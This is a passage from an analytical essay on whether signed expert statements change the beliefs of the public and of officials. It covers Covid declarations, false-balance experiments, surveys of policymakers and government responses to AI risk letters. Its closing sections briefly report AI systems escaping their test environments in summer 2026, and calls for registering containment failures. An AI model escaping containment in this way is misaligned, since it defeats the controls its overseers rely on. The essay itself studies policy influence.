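| Main demand | End lockdowns for people at low risk and let immunity build up through infection | Keep infections low with restrictions, testing and contact tracing until vaccines arrive |
| Vulnerable people | Protect them separately ("Focused Protection") | Too many to isolate, up to 30% of the population in some regions |
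| Who could sign | Anyone, with separate lists for scientists and doctors | Scientists, researchers and health professionals |
| Signatures | More than 900,000, including more than 15,000 in medical and public health science | About 6,900 |

The two totals can't be compared, because most people on the longer list were members of the public. Its organisers also checked names loosely at first, and Sky News found a "Dr Johnny Bananas" among the signers.

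John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist who had criticised lockdowns, compared the signers' standing instead. In a 2022 paper in *BMJ Open*, he found that 21 of the declaration's 47 leading signers (about 45%) and 15 of the memorandum's 34 (about 44%) were among the most cited scientists in their fields. In random samples of 30 from the longer lists, he found five highly cited scientists for the declaration and three for the memorandum, a difference that could easily be chance. But the memorandum's leading signers had far more followers on Twitter, which Ioannidis suggested had made their view look dominant among scientists.

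He showed that both lists included eminent scientists, which answers anyone who dismissed one side as cranks, but not that the profession was evenly divided. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 experts opposed focused protection and 1,000 favoured it. If 2% of the opponents signed one text and 18% of the supporters signed its rival, each list would have 180 names, and the signers of both could easily be equally eminent. Citations are also a doubtful measure of expertise here, because the leading signers came from 30 different fields. Critics also objected to his use of an index, invented by another scientist as a joke, that compares Twitter followers with citations.

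An official could have learned more from where the two texts conflicted. Postponing infections was worth much more if a vaccine was months away than if it was years away. The memorandum's signers expected vaccines within months, and on 9 November Pfizer and BioNTech announced that theirs worked. In October the official could have asked signers of each text how likely they thought a vaccine was by spring, and whether a high probability would change their advice. She could also have asked how to shield a grandmother who lived with schoolchildren.

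### One expert from each side

Journalists often cover a dispute by quoting one expert from each side, which critics call false balance when nearly all experts agree. A journalist who wants a dissenter can nearly always find one, so the quoted disagreement is almost as likely in a profession split 97 to 3 as in one split evenly, a likelihood ratio close to 1. A reader who mistakes the two experts for a random sample would put the ratio at about 8.6 in favour of an even split, because two experts picked at random would disagree half the time in an evenly split profession and about 6% of the time in one split 97 to 3.

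Experiments suggest that readers do make something like this mistake. In 2013 Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke gave students articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Students who read an article that presented both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism than those who read only the evidence against a link, and they were more likely to think that experts disagreed.

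Giving readers the true numbers doesn't fully solve the problem. Derek Koehler showed people how a panel of economists had voted on several questions, and for some questions he added a comment from one economist on each side. The comments made near-unanimous panels and divided ones seem more alike, even though people could see the vote counts. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found in 2014 that even a modest amount of scientific dissent lowered Americans' support for environmental policy. In a 2017 experiment by John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker, a news story that gave a climate contrarian equal space lowered perceived consensus, especially among supporters of free markets. Explaining to readers beforehand how such coverage misleads removed the effect.

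Credentials can also make false claims more convincing. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, Nohlen (2026) showed true and false climate statements to 5,121 people in five European countries. Appeals to authority raised agreement with the false statements relative to the true ones.

Megan Imundo and David Rapp reported in 2022 that adding a sentence on the weight of the evidence to an article that balanced both sides of climate change made the article less misleading. Reporters can write that sentence about climate change because researchers have counted the papers and surveyed the scientists. In October 2020, reporters had the lists of people who signed the Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum, but no comparable count or survey on Covid policy.

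## How policymakers respond to expert opinion

Almost all participants in the experiments so far were ordinary citizens who had no policy decisions to make. Mayors, legislators and ministers are fewer and harder to recruit, so researchers have run far fewer experiments on them, and most of those involved local officials and local issues.

### Why officials might differ from the public

Officials have more reason than voters to get the facts right. The political scientist Gaines explains that they may feel a moral duty to weigh evidence, and that they know voters and journalists will hold them to account. A voter who wrongly believes that needle exchanges encourage drug use loses little, but a mayor who closes one for that reason may have to explain a rise in HIV infections.

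Officials also get better information, because agencies estimate costs for them, committees question witnesses, and staff read documents on their behalf. But staff can weaken the effect of a signed statement, because a minister may see it only as one line in a briefing, without the names.

Lobbyists and executives reach officials in person. The newsletter mtslive reported in *7/28* that Sam Altman was due to meet the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Senator Mark Warner in the week of the July 2026 letter, to preview GPT-6 and discuss the Hugging Face break-in. If the three officials' views on AI changed that week, Altman could have been the cause as easily as the letter, which had 1,134 signatures.

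Politicians tend to hold stronger opinions than voters, and may lose votes if they change their minds. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) considers reasons for and against expecting politicians to be more biased than citizens, and makes no prediction either way.

### One sentence about what experts found

Lee (2021), in *Do Policymakers Listen To Experts?*, surveyed 690 American officials and legislative staff, from townships to state legislatures. They were almost evenly split between Democrats and Republicans. He chose three issues on which the experts' findings suit one party better than the other, and the survey went like this:

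1. Officials read a short description of needle exchanges, genetically modified (GM) food or rent control, including the main argument against it.
2. About half of them, chosen at random, read one more sentence. It reported that experts at several universities had concluded that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that GM food is safe to eat, or that rent control does not increase the overall availability of affordable housing.
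3. Everyone estimated what share of the relevant experts believed this, then gave their own position on the policy on a seven-point scale.
4. Those who had not seen the sentence now read it and answered both questions again.

The sentence named nobody and gave no number of experts, so it was closer to a consensus message without a percentage than to a signed statement.

Lee reports the results on scales from 0 to 1. Converted to percentage points and to steps on the seven-point scale, they are:

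| Issue | Rise in estimated expert agreement, compared with officials who didn't read the sentence | Shift in position towards the experts, same comparison | Shift in position when the same officials answered again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges | 8 points | 0.2 steps (could be chance) | 0.2 steps |
| GM food | 6 points | 0.5 steps | 0.4 steps |
| Rent control | 11 points | 0.5 steps | 0.3 steps |

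After receiving a consensus message, officials raised their estimates of expert agreement by about as much as ordinary people do. Their own positions also moved by up to half a step.

Some of them moved away from their party's position. Democrats were more inclined than Republicans to ban GM food, yet the sentence moved them about half a step away from a ban. It also moved them about 0.4 steps away from rent control, though the evidence for that shift is weaker. Republicans reading about needle exchanges raised their estimates of expert agreement by about 8 points but barely changed their position. This is consistent, because someone can accept that needle exchanges don't increase drug use and still oppose them for other reasons, just as the official could believe the October scientists about the danger and reject their remedy.

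When the same people answered twice, those who had disagreed with the experts moved about as far as the undecided, or farther. But this second design has no comparison group, and the repeated questions began "In light of this information", which encourages people to change their answers.

Lee also checked a simpler measure, the share of officials who sided with the experts at all. Opposition to rent control was 13% among Democrats who didn't read the sentence and 18% among those who did. Among Republicans, it was 49% and 70%. Reading the sentence therefore changed the position of about 6% of the Democrats who had not already agreed with the experts, and about 41% of such Republicans. The gap between the parties is smaller when measured in odds, which rose by a factor of 1.5 among Democrats and 2.4 among Republicans. Lee concludes that officials want to be accurate and also prefer some answers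 to others, and he doesn't claim to have ruled out partisan bias.

### Strong evidence and weak evidence

Daniel Bergan and three colleagues at Michigan State University compared good evidence with bad in a 2025 experiment, described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* They asked 232 elected local officials, including mayors, council members and school board members, about four policies. Conservatives tend to like two of them, stand-your-ground laws and focused deterrence (a strategy for reducing crime), and liberals tend to like the other two, cash assistance and rent control.

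Each official read real evidence, either strong or weak, on two of the four policies. For cash assistance, the strong evidence came from scholarly reviews of American programmes, which found no link between the programmes and people working less. The weak evidence was a local news story about one small programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it.

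One step is about twice the largest shift Lee found, but the sample is small. The contact list contained more than 15,000 officials, so if the researchers wrote to all of them, fewer than 2% took part. People who answer a survey about evidence may also value evidence more than their colleagues do.

The two experiments also moved officials in opposite directions on rent control. Lee's sentence about housing supply made them less favourable to it, while the research that Bergan's team chose made them more favourable by over a step. Both summaries may be accurate, since rent control could help existing tenants without adding any homes. But an official who responds to the first good summary she sees depends heavily on whoever selected the findings, whether that person briefed her or drafted a statement for experts to sign.

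A signed statement usually cites no studies, so officials who care about the quality of evidence might treat it more like the Birmingham news story than like the scholarly reviews. The signers' credentials might make up for this, but the experiment didn't test the effect of credentials.

### Legislators and school officials

Legislators don't seem to learn from experts any better than voters do. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) compared the two groups' beliefs about what policy proposals would cost, before and after they received expert research on the subject. Legislators' initial beliefs were inaccurate and biased. The research made their beliefs more accurate and more closely related to their positions on the proposals. Voters' initial beliefs and responses to the research were largely similar.

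However, legislators appeared to rely on accurate beliefs by the time they voted on bills. The study found no superior expertise or learning skills among them, so it attributes this accuracy to legislative institutions and procedures. If that is right, a warning may have more effect when it goes through a committee or a budget office than when it is sent directly to a legislator.

Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, measured how much officials learn and how much of it they keep. The 2,079 participants worked for state and local education agencies. Each predicted by how many standard deviations charter schools in a particular city would raise pupils' maths scores, and the average guess was 0.03. Each official then saw either nothing, a forecast of 0.04 by other officials, researchers' estimate of 0.25, or the researchers' estimate with a short explanation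 of the method, which compared pupils who won places in school lotteries with pupils who lost.

The analysis treats each new prediction as a weighted average:

new prediction = (1 − *w*) × old prediction + *w* × the figure shown

The weight *w* is 0 for an official who ignores the figure and 1 for one who adopts it completely. Nakajima used the group that saw nothing to correct for changes that would have happened anyway.

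| What officials saw | Weight straight away | Weight six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' estimate | 35.5% | 7.2% |
| Researchers' estimate with an explanation | 34.3% | 20.2% |

An official who guessed 0.03 and then saw the researchers' forecast of 0.25 would at first raise her estimate to about 0.11. Six weeks later, it would have fallen to 0.05 without the explanation, or 0.07 with it. Officials initially gave other officials' forecast a smaller weight, 24.8%, so they trusted researchers more than they trusted their peers.

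The explanation helped officials remember the estimate, but it didn't change their recommendations. In the follow-up survey, officials ranked policy issues for their own agency to consider. Those who had seen the explained estimate ranked charter schools about as high as everyone else did. This is a fairly weak test, because someone can believe that charter schools work and still think other problems are more urgent.

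When Nakajima asked officials to choose between pairs of studies, they preferred large studies, studies at several sites and studies of places like their own. Overall, they did not prefer randomised experiments to observational studies, but those who scored higher on a test of scientific reasoning were more likely to choose the experiments. If officials judge signed statements in the same way, they will notice the number of signatures before they ask how the organisers collected them.

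Evidence can change what officials do when the action is easy. Jonas Hjort and colleagues told a random group of Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Reminder letters are cheap and face little opposition, so this is close to the best case for evidence changing policy. Pacing AI development would be expensive and face much more opposition, so evidence is likely to have less influence there.

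### When the evidence is unwelcome

In November 2014 Baekgaard and colleagues invited all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark to take a survey, and 954 replied. Some respondents saw an invented table of how many parents were satisfied with two schools. At the first school 47 parents were satisfied and 9 were not, and at the second 107 were satisfied and 32 were not. The first school did better, with 84% satisfied compared with 77%, but a hasty reader might pick the second because more of its parents were satisfied.

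About three quarters of the councillors picked the right school when the schools were called A and B, whatever they thought about private companies running public services. When the researchers labelled one school public and the other private, the councillors' opinions strongly affected their answers. In this experiment and a matching one on road maintenance, between 84% and 98% of councillors answered correctly if the table fitted their views completely, and between 38% and 61% did if it contradicted them most strongly. Danish citizens who took the same tests showed a similar bias on schools but no clear bias on roads.

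Some of this could be sensible. With so few parents, the difference between the schools might easily be chance, and a councillor with good reasons to think public schools are better might doubt the table, although the question asked only about the table. The third experiment weakens this explanation. Councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after surgery or injury, using one, three or five rows of results, each showing about 83% success for one provider and 75% for the other. Five rows cover some 1,600 patients, and a gap that large would almost never arise by chance, so councillors should have relied less on their prior opinions than with one row. Instead, they relied on them more when the private provider was better. Extra rows made no reliable difference when the public provider was better, so the finding that more evidence increases reliance on prior opinions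 is less secure than the finding of bias.

Dahlmann and Petersen, who both worked on the Danish study, are more hopeful about the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they argue that few Danish politicians could stay credible for long while denying unambiguous evidence.

Holding politicians to account may not reduce their bias in the short run. In another experiment on the same kind of table, 889 Danish councillors judged which of two providers of elder care did better. Researchers told some of them in advance that they would have to write an argument suitable for somebody who disagreed. Councillors without this requirement were right 57% of the time when the table was least welcome and 92% of the time when it was most welcome. Those with the requirement were right 44% and 98% of the time. The requirement appeared to make ordinary citizens less biased,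 though that result is weaker. The increase in bias among politicians came from those with at least five years in office, and newly elected councillors didn't show it. Experienced politicians may have learned to treat a request to justify their answer as a request to defend their side.

Gaines's point about accountability holds only if voters and journalists reward politicians more for being right than for being consistent. An official who expects to defend her position on AI in a hostile interview next week may read a warning less fairly than one who has a quiet month to think about it.

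These results don't contradict Lee's. His officials read a conclusion that experts had already drawn, whereas the Danish councillors had to draw one from numbers, which gave them more chances to make mistakes that suited them. A plainly worded statement may therefore be a good way to reach politicians. But an official can interpret a phrase like "real risk" the way she wants about as easily as she can a table.

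### Officials who know the subject

Two Swedish experiments suggest that officials who know more about AI may dismiss a petition about it more easily, at least if it comes from the public.

In the first experiment, 1,669 politicians, most of them local, said which of five policy areas they knew best and which they knew least. They then imagined a group of voters asking them to back a proposal, which the researchers randomly drew from one of those two areas and chose so that the voters always disagreed with the politician. Politicians were less inclined to think that the voters understood the issue's complexity (by 0.28 steps on a seven-point scale), had based their opinion on facts (0.35), or spoke for the majority (0.17) when the proposal was in the area they knew best than when it was in the area they knew least. The effect was clearer among politicians with university degrees.

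In the second experiment, politicians who had just described an occasion when their expertise was useful were slightly less likely to admit doubts about their own decisions. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers found no clear sign that the exercise made them more closed-minded.

This matters because parliaments delegate issues to members who specialise in them. In a 2010 survey, 53% of Swedish members of parliament said they had a very good chance of influencing their party group's position within their own area of expertise, compared with 9% outside it. A petition such as the *Statement on Superintelligence*, most of whose 71,390 signers were members of the public, would therefore probably go to the legislators most inclined to discount it. The Swedish experiments don't show whether politicians who know a subject also discount other experts. They might instead give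 those experts more weight, because they recognise names that their colleagues don't.

### What governments did after the AI statements

In her annual speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out that year's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. She called for a global panel on AI comparable to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. She also offered start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train their models, so she evidently didn't see the warning as a reason for Europe to build less AI. The EU's AI Act was not a response to the statement, since the Commission had proposed it in April 2021.

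British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced on 7 June 2023, eight days after the statement appeared, that the UK would host a summit on AI safety. But he had already heard the warning in person from three of the statement's signatories. He met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before they signed, and his government's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats.

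American local officials also changed their views that year. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 of them in spring 2022 and about 500 in May and June 2023:

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The same, among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| The same, among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
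| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts credit the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with the wider surge in AI regulation, but they can't rule out other influences. Two possible ones are the pause letter and the extinction statement. The extinction statement came out on 30 May 2023, during the second survey, so anyone with the response dates could compare officials who replied just before it with those who replied just after, although the groups might be small. Across the two surveys, 52% of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Under Bayesian updating, people that unsure should respond strongly to good evidence.

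The July 2026 letter made a specific request of the US government, so a reply is easier to look for. The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reported that Representative Ted Lieu linked the letter to a proposed bill for an AI kill switch. The Trump administration had argued that international governance of AI would handicap the United States against China, though according to The Next Web this position might be softening. The White House does not appear to have answered the letter publicly.

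Officials had received several other appeals. Days earlier, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had backed a letter that presented openly released models as the way to safety. On 30 July, AI leaders wrote to the president about the Hugging Face break-in itself and called it a warning shot, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026).

Seven weeks later, eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) described lawmakers returning from their summer recess to urgent warnings, with little agreement on whether to intervene. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump still opposed regulation. But Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their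 AI bill.

It is unclear whether the October letter did any better, although officials in Canada and the US backed incident reporting at around the same time. The letter, published on 13 October, asked for an international body that would record failures to contain AI systems and eventually publish every incident. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has proposed an international "technology stability board" with a way to report incidents, but *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026) reports that he had raised the idea by 30 September. In the week the letter appeared, a US government body called the Super Intelligence Force met for the first time and told an official, Emil Michael, to set up incident reporting. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that decision without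 connecting it to the letter.

### Why a later policy doesn't show that a letter worked

The scientists who wrote in October and the Super Intelligence Force were both reacting to AI systems escaping their test environments that summer. When one event prompts both a letter and a policy, the policy can follow the letter closely even if nobody in government has read it. Organisers also tend to publish when governments are already paying attention, which makes letters look more influential than they are.

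A government's acting after an expert letter can be only weak evidence that the letter influenced it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts out 30% sure that the October letter influenced a government's plans. If it did, the government would set up incident reporting with probability 0.6. If it didn't, the summer's events would still have led to incident reporting with probability 0.5. Learning that the government set it up then gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which raises 30% to 34%. A peculiar detail would be much stronger evidence. If the scheme copied a rule that hardly anyone else had proposed, and the probability of that was 0.2 with the letter's influence and 0.01 without it, the ratio would be 20 and the 30% would rise to about 90%.

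A list of new policies can also understate an expert letter's influence, because a letter may change what officials believe without producing a law, or it may stop them from weakening a rule.

Quotation isn't proof of influence either. Nakajima's study separates research that directly shapes a decision from research that people use symbolically or politically. A minister who has already decided to regulate will happily quote 400 scientists. Several kinds of record could help to tell these cases apart:

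- Hearings, which show who raised a letter and whether anyone changed position afterwards. A legislator who mentions it while explaining a vote against her earlier view is better evidence than one who cites it for a bill she wrote two years ago.
- Briefing papers, above all successive drafts with dates. If a proposal for an incident register first appears in the draft after the letter, and the new text follows the letter's wording, the letter probably contributed. Drafts would also show whether staff passed on the names, the number of people asked, or neither.
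- Diaries of meetings. Altman's appointments in July are a reason to look for other routes by which the same message reached the same people. A diary may also show that organisers briefed officials before publication, in which case a policy could come before the letter and still owe something to it.

Officials' memories are less useful than any of these. It would be better to ask a group of officials for their probability estimates every few months, so that a record exists before the next letter appears.

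### The experiment nobody has run on officials

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that showed officials a signed statement. Officials in Lee's study read an unnamed group's conclusion, those in Bergan's read summaries of studies, and those in Nakajima's read an estimate. The best guess from these studies is that a statement would raise officials' estimates of expert agreement and shift some of their positions a little, mostly on issues where they hadn't made up their minds. Nakajima's follow-up suggests that the shift would fade, because a list of names comes without an explanation of how the organisers compiled it.

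A signed statement might influence officials more than an anonymous summary, because they can look up the signers, or less, because they can see that some signers work for companies with money at stake. The experiment proposed earlier for the public, which compares the same text with and without its signers, could test this on officials too. With 690 officials, as in Lee's survey, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.12, the average effect of consensus messages on belief, would require about as many people as Nakajima recruited. An experiment on the US Congress could not reliably detect an effect of that size even if all 535 voting members took part.
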